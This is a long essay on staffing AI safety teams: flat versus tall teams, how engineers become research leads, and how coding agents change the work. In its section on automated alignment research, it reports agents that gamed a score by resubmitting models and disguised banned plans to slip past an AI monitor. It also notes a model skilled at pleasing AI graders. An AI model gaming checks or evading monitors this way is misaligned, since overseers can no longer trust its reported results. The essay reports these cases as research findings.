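Larger studies of scientific teams offer some evidence on what happens when a few people direct and many others support them. In *Flat teams drive scientific innovation*, Xu, Wu and Evans (2022) used 89,575 records of authors' contributions to papers in *Nature*, *Science*, *PNAS* and *PLOS ONE*. They grouped activities that the same people tended to do, classing conceiving, designing, supervising, interpreting and writing as leadership, and collecting data, performing experiments and analyzing results as support.

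They then calculated the share of a paper's authors who had done any leadership work:

lead ratio = authors in leading roles ÷ all authors

A ratio of 1 describes a completely flat team, in which everyone helps to lead. Suppose two researchers direct a project together and then hire three engineers who only build and run the experiments. The ratio falls from 1 to 2/5, or 0.4, which makes the team "tall". If two of those engineers also help to interpret the results, the ratio is 4/5, or 0.8. So hiring engineers makes a team tall only if the engineers don't help to direct the project.

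Most papers don't state who did what, so Xu and colleagues trained a model to estimate each author's role from other information, such as the authors' earlier careers. They applied it to about 16.4 million papers from 1950 to 2015. Flat teams, which have less hierarchy than tall ones, more often combined topics in unusual ways, while tall teams more often developed existing ideas. Papers from tall teams received more citations in their first ten years, but those from flat teams had received more after 20 years. In tall teams, leaders published more and supporting authors published less.

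These patterns held when Xu and colleagues compared the same person's work in different teams of the same size, which makes it less likely that flat teams simply attract more original people. But they acknowledged that the causes remained unclear, and the type of project could easily explain some of the pattern. A researcher with a well-understood plan can hire people to carry it out, whereas three people starting on a strange new idea may all still be trying to work out what it means.

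The measurements are also rough. The estimated ratios had a correlation of 0.66 with the real ones, so they captured a bit less than half of the variation. *Not Just Large* (Liu, Xie and colleagues, 2026) calculated the same ratio for 150,817 papers from *PNAS* and seven *PLOS* journals and reported quite different figures. In about half the papers from outside China, Japan and South Korea, more than three-quarters of the authors had leading roles. Xu and colleagues had found that only about 40% of authors had leading roles in a set of journals that included *PNAS* and *PLOS ONE*.

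The two groups also disagree about the trend. Xu and colleagues estimated that the share of papers with a ratio below 0.5 rose from 50% in 1950 to 70% in 2015. Liu and colleagues found that teams became flatter between 2009 and 2016 in all 15 countries they studied. The groups used different periods and journals but were trying to measure the same thing, and some of the disagreement probably comes from how they interpreted the contribution statements. A lab therefore shouldn't treat any particular ratio as a target.

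The findings apply best to a team looking for a new research direction. MIRI wanted new foundations for AI, so its flat structure may have suited the research even though it made engineers harder to hire. Google DeepMind mostly wants to develop ideas it already has, and tall teams seem to do more of that. A team that expects dangerous AI within a few years may also care little about which papers people will cite in 20 years.

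Neither study measured whether the research made anything safer. Both looked only at published papers, so they would not count the work of an engineer who spent a year building tools that every team in the company used. At most, they give a lab that wants original research some reason to let its engineers help design and interpret experiments.

### Engineers who also make AI more capable

A team's work can have effects the team doesn't want. Some critics of frontier labs argue that software engineers shouldn't work there at all, even on safety. The labs put far more effort into making AI more powerful than into making it safe, and the critics think safety work often helps make AI more powerful or gives the company an excuse to continue. They expect one more safety engineer to do little to change that.

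The critics' clearest example is training models on human feedback. The OpenAI safety team that hired Ziegler was working on this method, which later became a major reason chatbots were good enough to sell. The critics worry that other safety research will follow the same path. A company could use a test for dangerous abilities to measure its progress in building them, and a better understanding of how models work might help it train new ones more efficiently.

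Engineering probably carries this risk more often than research direction does. A lead's insight about why a deception test is misleading has few other uses, but faster training code will speed up almost anything a company wants to train. Shah has said the kind of alignment research he favors looks "very, very, very similar to capabilities research". He meant that AI systems that can speed up one should be able to speed up the other, but the similarity would also explain how an engineer on a safety team could end up helping both.

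Shah recommends the work anyway. He argues that companies' own safety teams are "probably the biggest force" in making AI systems safe at a technical level. Only a company's staff can change its models, so an outside researcher with an excellent method still needs somebody inside to adopt it. Google DeepMind's use of Redwood's ideas about control supports this.

But his argument doesn't fully answer the critics. An engineer could have more influence on safety inside a company than anywhere else and still do more harm than good by speeding up the development of dangerous systems. Whether the benefit outweighs the harm depends on three things nobody has good figures for: what the company would have done without that engineer, how much sooner it releases stronger models because of the hire, and how much risk those models carry.

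How much a safety engineer helps a company train stronger models probably depends a lot on the task. An engineer who builds a monitor for the company's internal AI agents helps less than one on the same safety team who makes training faster. The critics would reply that a good monitor might also lead the company to give its agents more freedom.

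## Whether engineering jobs produce future research leads

Alignment teams are short of senior people who can direct research. Engineers who learn to do so ease that shortage, but the rest add to the work that senior people direct. No lab or safety organization seems to have published the share of its engineers who go on to lead research. The available evidence comes from interviews with employers, a few individual careers, surveys of people who took training programs, and studies of scientists in other fields.

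### Contributors and leads

A research contributor may make many good decisions while carrying out experiments, but a research lead is responsible for whether the experiments were worth doing. Ryan Kidd, who co-directs MATS Research, wrote in *Parallelizing AI alignment research* (2023) that a lead also needs to "own" a threat model (an account of how AI might cause harm) and a theory of how the research would help. A lead who has thought both through can tell when a new kind of AI system has made a project less useful. Kidd thought this was especially important in alignment because researchers have little "ground truth" to check their ideas against.

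He also argued that more contributors can finish an existing project sooner, while more leads let the field pursue more projects at once. For example, MIRI had a long hiring freeze, but it immediately hired five people when one particular researcher joined.

Kidd thought contributors were fairly easy to train or hire. Bootcamps such as MLAB and ARENA rely on machine learning tutors, who are plentiful, so other organizations can copy these bootcamps without using up alignment researchers' time. He also thought engineers were cheaper than scientists, though the UK AI Security Institute now expects to start most of its scientists and engineers on the same pay. His memo lists points for discussion and offers little evidence for most of them. It also doesn't describe every team, since Google DeepMind's safety team has plenty of ideas and needs more people to carry them out.

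### Connectors, Iterators and Amplifiers

*Talent needs of technical AI safety teams* (2024), by yams (a username), Jones and colleagues at MATS, divides people in the field into three types. The report is based on 31 interviews with senior researchers, organization leaders, funders and others.

| Type | Main strength | How people develop it | Demand in 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Connector | Linking theory to experiments and starting new lines of research | Long study and repeated debate with other researchers | Low, except for people with a strong record |
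| Iterator | Running experiments quickly and choosing good follow-ups | Many experiments, plus engagement with the field's debates | High almost everywhere |
| Amplifier | Managing people and projects, and communicating | Ordinary work experience, plus some knowledge of the field | High at organizations with 10 to 30 staff |

A research lead can be a Connector or an experienced Iterator. Small organizations had little use for another Connector because most existed to pursue one founder's ideas. Safety teams at frontier labs wanted experienced Iterators to work through their backlog of experiments.

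Yams and colleagues listed Iterators separately from machine learning engineers. An Iterator can take a question that nobody has yet turned into an experiment and work out what to run. They found that organizations with fewer than ten staff preferred Iterators to machine learning engineers. Many Iterators had been fast, productive engineers before they entered AI safety, so a software engineer can become one. However, people from outside the field could need six months or more of further training. Experienced Iterators could develop good research taste, although "some may never lead teams of their own".

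Engineers can also become Amplifiers. Several interviewees at growing organizations noticed that people with strong research vision were often worse at compromise, so they hired managers who worked well with others and left the vision to existing leaders. An engineer who moves into such a job can free up a research lead's time to supervise more people, but does not become a research lead.

In late 2025 employers still mostly wanted Iterators, but most of the technical organizations MATS Research interviewed now expected Connectors to become more valuable within two years, because AI would do more of the routine experimental work. MATS Research itself thought that training people to set research agendas might help the field more than training people to work on existing ones.

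These forecasts are uncertain, because the people interviewed in 2024 made inconsistent predictions about future needs and MATS Research hadn't formally checked how well the earlier report held up. If the newer forecast is right, a lab that hires an engineer to run experiments today may soon need that person to decide which experiments to run.

### Learning by watching and learning by choosing

An engineering job could teach the judgment a research lead needs. Engineers who work beside a good lead see many experiments, including the ones that fail, and hear why the lead stopped some of them. For instance, an engineer on Anthropic's blackmail experiments could have watched the team abandon a method while its test score was still improving. Seeing the audit results and hearing the argument over what they meant would probably teach more than reading the finished paper.

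Engineers can also spend years running experiments without practicing how to choose a research question, because somebody else always chooses it. Suppose a lead considers 20 ideas in a year, rejects 17 and gives the other three to engineers. The engineers learn how those three experiments turned out, but they may never hear what was wrong with the other 17 ideas, and rejecting bad ideas is a large part of research taste.

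Garicano's model also implies that workers learn less when they can easily ask a specialist. A lead who answers every question within minutes keeps the experiment moving, but the engineer would get more practice if they had to propose an answer first.

Feedback on the choice of research questions is also slow. An engineer finds out within hours whether a program runs, but it may take a year to learn whether a question was worth asking. Someone who chooses three large questions a year makes only 15 such choices in five years, and an engineer who chooses none has to learn from other people's choices.

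### How fast a lab can produce leads

A simple model shows how these effects can change the number of leads over time. Suppose each lead has N engineers, a share p of the engineers become leads each year, and a share a of the leads depart. The number of leads then grows each year by

N × p − a

In a hypothetical example, one lab has five engineers per lead, and 4% of its engineers become leads each year. Another has ten engineers per lead, but only 1% of them become leads each year. Both labs lose 10% of their leads a year. The first lab's number of leads grows by 5 × 4% − 10% = 10% a year. The second lab's number of leads stays the same, because 10 × 1% − 10% = 0.

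| Years from start | Leads, with five engineers each | Their engineers | Leads, with ten engineers each | Their engineers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 50 | 10 | 100 |
| 5 | 16 | 81 | 10 | 100 |
| 8 | 21 | 107 | 10 | 100 |
| 10 | 26 | 130 | 10 | 100 |

The growing lab starts with half as many engineers as the other lab and has more after a little over seven years. Its total engineering work since the start catches up after roughly 14 years. Over the first five years, it gets about 305 engineer-years of work, compared with 500 at the other lab.

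A lab that expects to need most of its safety work within five years therefore has a good reason to choose ten engineers per lead, provided it already has enough good questions for them. If it is short of questions, the comparison changes much sooner, because the growing lab has an extra lead after one year. A lab that expects the work to continue for 15 years should care much more about p.

The two labs could differ only in how their leads spend their time. Suppose a lead has 20 hours a week for mentoring and each engineer needs two of them for questions about current experiments, so the lead can support ten engineers. If the lead spends another two hours a week teaching each engineer to choose and judge projects, the lead can support only five. The teaching then produces more leads only if it more than doubles p. If it raised p from 1% to 2%, the lab would have half the engineers and produce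 no more leads than before.

Some evidence suggests that a mentor's available time affects how much people learn. In a MATS survey of former fellows, the mentors who provided less value generally had very little time or less mentoring experience. The survey doesn't show how much p would change, and the respondents were judging a short fellowship, not a job.

Boothby, Milojević and colleagues (2022), in *Consistent churn of early career researchers*, used an equivalent formula for American science as a whole:

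growth = turnover × (replacement rate − 1)

Turnover is the share of researchers who leave each year, and the replacement rate is the number who enter for each one who leaves. In the model of leads, turnover is a and the replacement rate is N × p / a, which is 2 for the growing lab and 1 for the other lab. Boothby and colleagues used the publication records of 3.5 million researchers to estimate an average turnover of 11% a year and a replacement rate of 1.26 between 1990 and 2010. At those rates, the number of researchers grows by about 3% a year.

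The 11% is close to the 10% in the example, but it counts people who stopped publishing, and researchers at the start of their careers were the most likely to do so. Leads may leave research less often than that but leave a particular lab more often, since a lead who moves to another lab's alignment team is still in the field.

Boothby and colleagues also cite an estimate that a professor trains about seven doctoral researchers on average, though one would be enough to replace the professor. They suggest that professors take on students partly for the work the students do. An alignment lab could likewise hire many engineers for their present work without needing or expecting many of them to become leads.

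The model leaves out leads hired from elsewhere and assumes that new leads are as good as existing ones. It also assumes that the lab can immediately find engineers for each new lead and replace every engineer it promotes. A lab that can't do this will grow more slowly than the table shows.

### Engineers who went on to direct research

Daniel Ziegler was a new engineer at OpenAI in 2018 and one of Redwood's most experienced machine learning people by October 2021, so an engineer can reach a fairly senior position within a few years. His career path doesn't establish how much of Redwood's research he directed, or how much he learned from carrying out other people's ideas at OpenAI.

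Buck Shlegeris, who helped run Redwood, is a clearer case of a software engineer who came to set research direction. Yams and colleagues name him as an example of a Connector. But if Steinhardt was right that Shlegeris was stronger at concepts than at experiments, his career is good evidence that former engineers can lead research, but weaker evidence that they learn to lead it by running experiments for years.

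DeepMind also had a research engineer senior enough to be listed as last author on a paper, but Catherine Olsson was still learning to choose a research direction on her own after about two years in the field.

These cases don't show what share of engineers become research leads, because calculating that requires knowing how many engineers were hired. Ten former engineers who now lead teams would be 20% of a group of 50 but 1% of a group of 1,000. The model also needs a yearly rate. If a lab hired 100 engineers and 15 had become leads five years later, the rate would be about 3% a year among those who weren't yet leads.

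MATS has better records than most organizations, but they cover its fellows rather than people hired as engineers. Its 2024 survey received replies from 72 former fellows, or 46% of those from its first four programs. Of those who replied, 49% were working or interning on alignment or the related field of AI control, and another 29% were doing alignment research independently. Some had founded organizations, including Apollo Research and Timaeus. The survey didn't count how many led research, and people with successful careers may have been more willing to answer it.

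By 2026 MATS had supported 446 fellows. It reported that about 80% of its alumni worked directly in AI safety or security and that around 10% had co-founded AI safety startups. The share of co-founders is an imperfect measure of how many alumni lead research, because a co-founder may run the business while someone else directs the research, and a person can direct research without founding anything.

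MATS also tries to choose people who are already close to leading. Kidd told Jacob Haimes, host of the podcast *Into AI Safety*, that the program picks the applicants it can move fastest into research lead and field-building roles, rather than those it can improve the most. In scoring applicants for experimental research in summer 2026, MATS gave research skills half the weight and software engineering skill only about 10%. A lab that hires people for their software skills therefore shouldn't expect a tenth of them to found research organizations.

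ARENA accepts more people with engineering backgrounds, but it last surveys them on the final day of the course. It would have to survey them again several years later to learn whether any of them choose research questions for other people.

### Scientists who never lead a paper

Other sciences have much longer records. *Changing demographics of scientific careers*, by Staša Milojević, Filippo Radicchi and John Walsh (2018), followed scientists in three fields over half a century. The share who published only as supporting authors, never leading a paper, rose from 25% in the 1960s to 60%. The time it took for half of a starting group to leave fell from 35 years for those who started in the 1960s to only five by the 2010s.

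Georgia Tech's *Study Finds Dramatic Growth in Numbers of “Supporting Scientists” on Research Teams* reports on a sample of about 71,000 astronomers, 21,000 ecologists and 18,000 robotics researchers. Walsh blamed the growth in supporting scientists on the need for large teams and the competition for research money, which push labs toward a factory-like division of labor. He said universities lack a career system that recognizes supporting scientists' contributions.

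The figures are a reason to worry about specialization in research teams, but they don't show that supporting work prevents people from learning to lead. Shorter careers could explain part of the increase, because someone who leaves after five years has had less time to lead a paper than someone who stays for 35. The study also treats the first-named author as the leader, though someone else may have chosen the question.

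In *Task specialization across research careers*, Robinson-Garcia, Costas and colleagues trained a model on contribution statements from 70,694 medical and life science papers, then used it to estimate the roles of 222,925 authors across their careers. "Specialized" scientists mostly performed experiments and analyzed data, which makes them the nearest match to research engineers. "Leaders" were more involved in designing experiments and writing papers. "Supporting" scientists did relatively little of any task on each paper.

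Of the scientists still publishing at least 30 years after their first paper, 98% had specialized in hands-on work in their first five years. About 85% of all the junior scientists had too, so those who lasted had not started very differently from the rest, and the 98% figure seems to be only weak evidence for learning by watching.

The contrast was much greater among scientists five to 15 years into their careers, where 84% of leaders reached the next stage, compared with 30% of specialized and 16% of supporting scientists. Leaders sometimes moved into the other two roles, but few specialized or supporting scientists became leaders. If alignment careers follow the same pattern, an engineer's first few years may be the best time to begin choosing research questions.

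There are reasons to be careful with that conclusion. The sample included some scientists who hadn't been publishing long enough to reach the next stage, so the percentages aren't true survival rates. The model also used publication frequency to estimate people's roles, and people who publish often may be more likely to stay for other reasons. Universities offer few permanent jobs to people who mainly run experiments, so some specialized scientists may have left because nobody would pay them to continue, not because they hadn't learned to lead. A frontier lab, by contrast, can keep an excellent engineer for decades.

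University research software engineers, who build and maintain programs for scientists, might be a closer comparison. These studies don't separate them from other authors, and they omit any engineer who was never listed as an author, even one whose software supported 50 papers.

### Giving engineers practice at choosing

Engineers can practice directing research on small projects they choose themselves, where a bad choice wastes two weeks' work instead of the year's work it would waste on a major experiment. An engineer who spends one day a week on projects that each take ten working days can finish about five a year. For each, they choose a question, decide what result would answer it and explain what to do next.

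The lead still has to discuss these projects. If this takes half an hour a week per engineer, each engineer needs two and a half hours of the lead's time instead of two, and the span falls from ten to eight. The lab will then produce leads faster than before if p rises from 1% to more than 1.25%. That improvement is small enough to make the experiment worth trying, even though the lab also gives up a fifth of the engineers' time.

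Leads can also give engineers some practice on existing projects. Yams and colleagues observed that experienced Iterators make strong predictions about how an experiment will turn out. An engineer could write down a prediction before hearing the lead's, and later do the same with an interpretation of the result. The lead can then explain any differences. This takes much less time than a separate project, though it doesn't teach an engineer to come up with research questions.

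Advising outside researchers lets an engineer practice directing research while someone else runs the experiments. Google DeepMind encourages interested members of its safety team to do this, partly because some of their project ideas don't require access to a frontier lab. Many MATS fellows have advised newcomers through AI Safety Camp and SPAR, two programs that require less commitment from mentors. Kidd told Haimes that this gives fellows experience as research leads.

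Google DeepMind also reports that many of its alumni now work full-time in safety, including at Anthropic, OpenAI and the UK AI Security Institute. It presents this as a benefit of its outside advising, so these alumni seem to be the people who received advice. Their careers don't show whether giving advice made the team's own engineers better at directing research.

The evidence that mentoring improves research taste is also thin. MATS fellows in the winter 2023–24 program rated their own taste an average of 1.35 points higher out of 10 by the end. They reported larger gains in technical depth (1.53 points) and breadth of knowledge (1.93). Their mentors thought that 16% of the 56 fellows they assessed could found a new AI safety research organization. However, the fellows were rating themselves after just spending months on the program, and the mentors' assessments were predictions.

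Practicing research can take time away from becoming a better engineer. One former fellow who had worked as a machine learning engineer told MATS that staying in that job would plausibly have improved their engineering more, because it involved harder technical problems. Some engineers will prefer those problems, and a lab that promotes only research leads may lose these engineers.

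## How coding agents change what engineers contribute

Alignment teams hire engineers to build and run experiments, and coding agents can now do much of that work. People still have to tell the agents what to build, check the code and the experiment, and fit the result into large production systems. Agents may replace research engineers, or each engineer may supervise several agents, which would require more research taste than research engineering used to.

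### How much labs use agents

OpenAI's research organization logged 3.1 workdays of agent effort for every eight hours of human work, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*. In June 2026, its agents were still doing less than its people. By mid-August, the median researcher who used coding agents had usage worth more than $600 a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers, and those at the 90th percentile had more than $7,000. A growing number ran four or more agents at once. These figures measure effort, so they don't establish that agents did three times as much useful work as people.

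Google's experience suggests the gain may be much smaller. Its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) found no significant end-to-end acceleration of the company's AI research and development. AI was automating some of the work, but people remained involved.

Both companies' accounts cover AI research in general. No lab seems to have published how its alignment staff now divide their time between writing code, checking agents' work and deciding what to study. In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) warned that existing data come mostly from benchmarks, which may not reflect what happens in real workplaces. They want companies to track how researchers spend their time, among other measures.

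### What happens when engineering becomes ten times faster

Suppose engineering takes 70% of a project and agents make it ten times faster. By the speed-up formula, the project goes

1 / (0.3 + 0.7/10) ≈ 2.7

times faster. A ten-week project shrinks to 3.7 weeks. Three of those weeks are research direction, which now takes about 81% of the time.

The effect on hiring depends on who directs the work. If a lead does all three weeks of directing for each project, the lead can direct one project every three weeks, with or without agents. That pace keeps 7/3, or about 2.3, engineers busy without agents, but only about a quarter of one engineer's time is needed with them. A team whose lead was already fully occupied would get no extra research from the agents, but could do the same research with far fewer engineers.

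If engineers can do half of the directing, such as checking comparisons and interpreting routine results, the lead spends only a week and a half on each project and can direct twice as many.

| Who directs | Projects per lead in 30 weeks | Engineers per lead without agents | Engineers per lead with agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lead does all of it | 10 | 2.3 | 0.2 |
| Engineers do half of it | 20 | 5.7 | 1.5 |

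The figures are illustrative and leave out mentoring. They also assume that directing a project takes no longer when agents do the engineering, which may be optimistic, since someone has to check the agents' code. Still, the engineers who add most to a team with good agents are those who can take over some of the lead's decisions.

### Specifying and checking the work

An engineer who delegates to an agent has to write down much that a colleague would understand without being told. In the house-seller project, an agent told only to minimize belief misalignment could train the seller to say almost nothing, which would leave the buyer's beliefs unchanged and the score close to zero. The engineer would have to specify that the seller must still try to sell the house, which data the agent may use, and which other abilities the model must keep.

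More capable models don't necessarily need less of this. In *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) wrote that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra solves extremely hard problems but has great difficulty working out what the user wanted. He also thought it was very good at producing whatever an AI grader would rate highly. That is one critic's view of one model, but such a fault is particularly awkward in alignment research, where AI graders score many of the experiments.

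Checking the result also takes experience. Some frontier-lab teams told MATS Research in late 2025 that their ways of working had "completely changed" in three years, as they moved toward agents that build entire features. Senior engineers got much more out of these tools than junior ones. The senior engineers noticed when an agent had designed something badly and told it how to fix it, while juniors often accepted the code and accumulated a tangled codebase that somebody later had to rewrite. Agents have improved a lot since those interviews, so they may now write less code that needs rewriting.

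Experiments would still need checking even if agents wrote better code, because a program with no bugs can run an experiment that lacks the right baseline. Ziegler's Atari program did what he had written it to do, and only a comparison with someone else's score revealed the problem.

### Agents as alignment researchers

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) is the most direct test of agents on alignment work. Chen, Wen and Kirchner chose ten failures that public benchmarks already measure, including deception, sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken belief) and jailbreaks (disguised requests that get a model to help with something harmful). For each failure, they picked a small open model with plenty of room to improve and had five Claude Opus 4.8 agents look for a training method that would fix the failure.

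The agents began with a survey of earlier research that other agents had compiled. Each agent then chose a method and described it in a short paper before seeing any results. An AI monitor read the code and rejected forbidden shortcuts, such as training on benchmark questions or on a stronger model's answers. If the code passed, the agent trained the model for about 30 minutes on one processor and posted its score where the other agents could see it. The agents repeated this process for up to 48 hours.

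On each benchmark, the score was the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

(score after training − score before) ÷ (perfect score − score before)

The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of this share over three to five benchmarks, so they had to improve on every benchmark. A method that achieved 80% of the possible improvement on two benchmarks and none on a third would have an ordinary average of 53%, but a geometric mean of zero.

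The best methods achieved between 26% (for sycophancy) and 96% (for reward hacking) of the possible improvement. Reward hacking means exploiting a loophole in a goal instead of doing what the user wants. For all ten failures, the best method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents didn't know about. The gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger.

Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 researchers, who averaged 2.5 years of work in AI safety and had up to eight hours each. The ideas covered seven of the failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after about six hours on average. According to Anthropic, the agents closed 85% of the gap on deception, while the human researchers closed 20%.

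The agents had an advantage over the researchers. The researchers submitted an idea without seeing how it scored, while the agents tried roughly 150 methods per failure and learned from each score. The best of 150 noisy scores is also partly due to luck. A person with a fast engineer and 150 attempts would have done better too, and Chen and colleagues don't treat the result as a direct comparison.

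The agents' lower cost is harder to dismiss. An agent cost about $4 an hour in model fees, so five agents working for 48 hours would cost $960, plus the cost of the processors. A researcher paid the study's rate of $150 an hour would earn $1,200 in eight hours. A human engineer seems unlikely to compete on work that consists of trial and error measured by a reliable score.

Starting the agents from a human idea didn't help either. Thirty runs that began with one did about as well as 30 in which the agents chose their own direction. But all the agents had read the same survey of human research, so the experiment tested only whether they needed a researcher's suggestion for that particular run, not whether they could have managed without human ideas.

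### What people still did

People chose the ten failures and decided how to measure them. Before accepting a benchmark, they read about 25 of its questions and 25 model answers to check that it was sound. This check mattered a lot because when the agents worked against only one benchmark, their gains didn't carry over to others. People also kept the final test hidden and designed the monitor.

The monitor was needed, because a later check found cheating in 39 of the 1,601 attempts. In 26 of them, the agent resubmitted the same model, hoping for a luckier score. In others, an agent made training data that copied a benchmark's format or tried to disguise a banned plan to get it past the reviewer. None of these attempts became a method that Chen and colleagues reported, but an engineer who simply took the highest score could have picked a lucky one.

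The experiment also left the hardest part of implementation work mostly undone. The winning methods had to preserve general knowledge, arithmetic and the ability to follow instructions, and all ten passed that check. Yet scores for following instructions fell in every case, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them. The check missed these drops because, with only 200 test questions, it could reliably detect only drops of more than about 11 to 13 points. Google DeepMind's implementers have to protect roughly 100 requirements, and a 10-point drop in one of them would probably stop a release.

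Agents have also made some progress on larger models. Chen and colleagues had an agent running Claude Sonnet 5 train an early version of the somewhat stronger Claude Opus 4.8, which hadn't yet had most of its alignment training. In about 60 hours, the agent tried more than 50 sets of training data and raised the model's score on a behavioral audit to 65%, close to the 72% scored by the version Anthropic released. The audit covered only the same ten failures, and nobody tested whether the improvement would survive further training on other tasks.

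### Judging which research is worth doing

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested how well models judge which of two safety research proposals is better, a part of research that has no benchmark score. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals. Experienced researchers rated each one from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their ratings. Baig and colleagues kept only the 92 pairs of proposals for which the researchers were confident in the comparison and the ratings differed by at least two points.

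Other researchers' ratings agreed with these preferences an estimated 77% of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed 60% of the time. Nearly all the others were close to the 50% expected from guessing, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol, which were among the leading models on general tests of agents. With 92 pairs, random guessing would usually score between 40% and 60%, so even Fable 5's result is only weak evidence of skill.

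There are reasons to be cautious about the human score too. Before the discussions and the filtering for confidence, agreement among researchers was only 53%, so experienced people don't reliably have the same research taste. One reader of *TASTE* on LessWrong objected that neither the people nor the models had enough resources to form a considered opinion. Nobody carried out the proposals either, so a model that disagreed with the researchers could have been right.

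*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) avoided that last problem by scoring results instead of opinions. It gave models and 24 human experts eight fixed problems in AI development, such as choosing training data. Each participant described an experiment, a separate coding agent built and ran it, and the participant read the report and designed the next one. The study measured taste by how much computing time a participant needed to reach a given score, so a model that needs 10 hours has twice the taste of an expert who needs 20 to reach the same score.

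On this measure Claude Opus 5.5 had 2.3 times the taste of the best expert on each problem, with a wide uncertainty range of 1.15 to 4.37 times, at about a thirtieth of the average cost. Jaffe and Sherburn chose the problems themselves, and deliberately picked ones with quick feedback and easily verified results. Their experiment is therefore compatible with *TASTE*. Models seem to be good at deciding what to try next when they can soon check their choice against a score, and poor at predicting which project experienced researchers would consider worth starting.

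That boundary doesn't match the one between engineering and research direction. Agents can already make some decisions that a lead used to make, while some engineering still needs people, such as building a trustworthy benchmark. An engineer who turns a vague worry into a sound measurement gives agents a problem they can work on for days. The measurement also needs to be checked afterward because it can stop being informative, as the test score did in Anthropic's blackmail experiments.

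*IdeaTaste* (2026) compared more than 90,000 AI-written proposals with the work of human researchers in four areas of AI. The models were better at finding the general directions people were pursuing than at turning them into concrete approaches. Experts who didn't know which proposals came from AI marked the AI proposals down most on their chances of success. So a lead can't safely choose a direction and leave all the details to agents. An experienced engineer can often help work out a practical approach.

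### Do agents replace research engineers?

Coding agents have already replaced human engineers in some settings. In Jaffe and Sherburn's study, human experts directed work on eight research problems while a coding agent did all the building and running. Each experiment ran on one processor, as much early alignment research does. A lead with good agents may not need to hire an engineer just to carry out clearly specified experiments of that size.

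The organizations that MATS Research interviewed expected to need fewer junior people for technical execution within two to five years. John Teichman, who carried out the interviews, added that labs were starting to look for people who could run experiments quickly and had "extreme research taste".

Outside such self-contained experiments, the case for replacing engineers is much weaker. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the standard Epoch sets for its employees. Google also found that people remained involved in its AI research even as AI automated parts of it. Engineers on a large production system have to work around undocumented behavior and other teams' priorities, and someone has to be responsible for failures.

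The evidence that engineers are becoming supervisors of coding agents is strongest for experienced engineers. OpenAI's researchers already run several agents at a time, and the UK AI Security Institute requires its engineers to be able to supervise them. Whether this helps a research lead depends on how many questions reach the lead. Suppose an engineer's agents produce 40 decisions a week that need human judgment. If the engineer can settle 36 of them, the lead gets only four, but if the engineer passes them all on, the agents have made the shortage of senior time worse.

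Supervising may also be a temporary job. Jaffe and Sherburn estimated that the best models' taste, as they measure it, had doubled about every three months since December 2025. If this improvement continues and spreads to problems with slower feedback, engineers will have less to judge. *TASTE* gives some reason to doubt that it will spread quickly. Even so, a lab that hires an engineer for the next five years can't assume that today's division of work will last that long.

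Senior engineers learned to spot bad code partly by writing a lot of it as juniors. If labs stop hiring juniors because agents are cheaper, they will have fewer people to promote into the jobs that agents can't do. Juniors might learn the same skill faster by reviewing agents' work beside an experienced engineer, but nobody seems to have tested this.

Hiring has started to change accordingly. Google DeepMind's safety team told applicants in 2026 that it mostly cares how productive they will be with strong coding agents. It allows unlimited use of agents in every engineering interview and expects most candidates who don't use them to fail. MATS, by contrast, tested research taste by asking about 394 applicants to its summer 2026 program to evaluate a hypothetical research direction, and it marked some of them as having cheated by misusing AI tools, according to MATS's *Does the research-taste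 work test predict rankings?* An employer that wants engineers to supervise agents has reason to use both kinds of test, because someone who gets a lot of work out of an agent may still fail to notice when an experiment is wrong.
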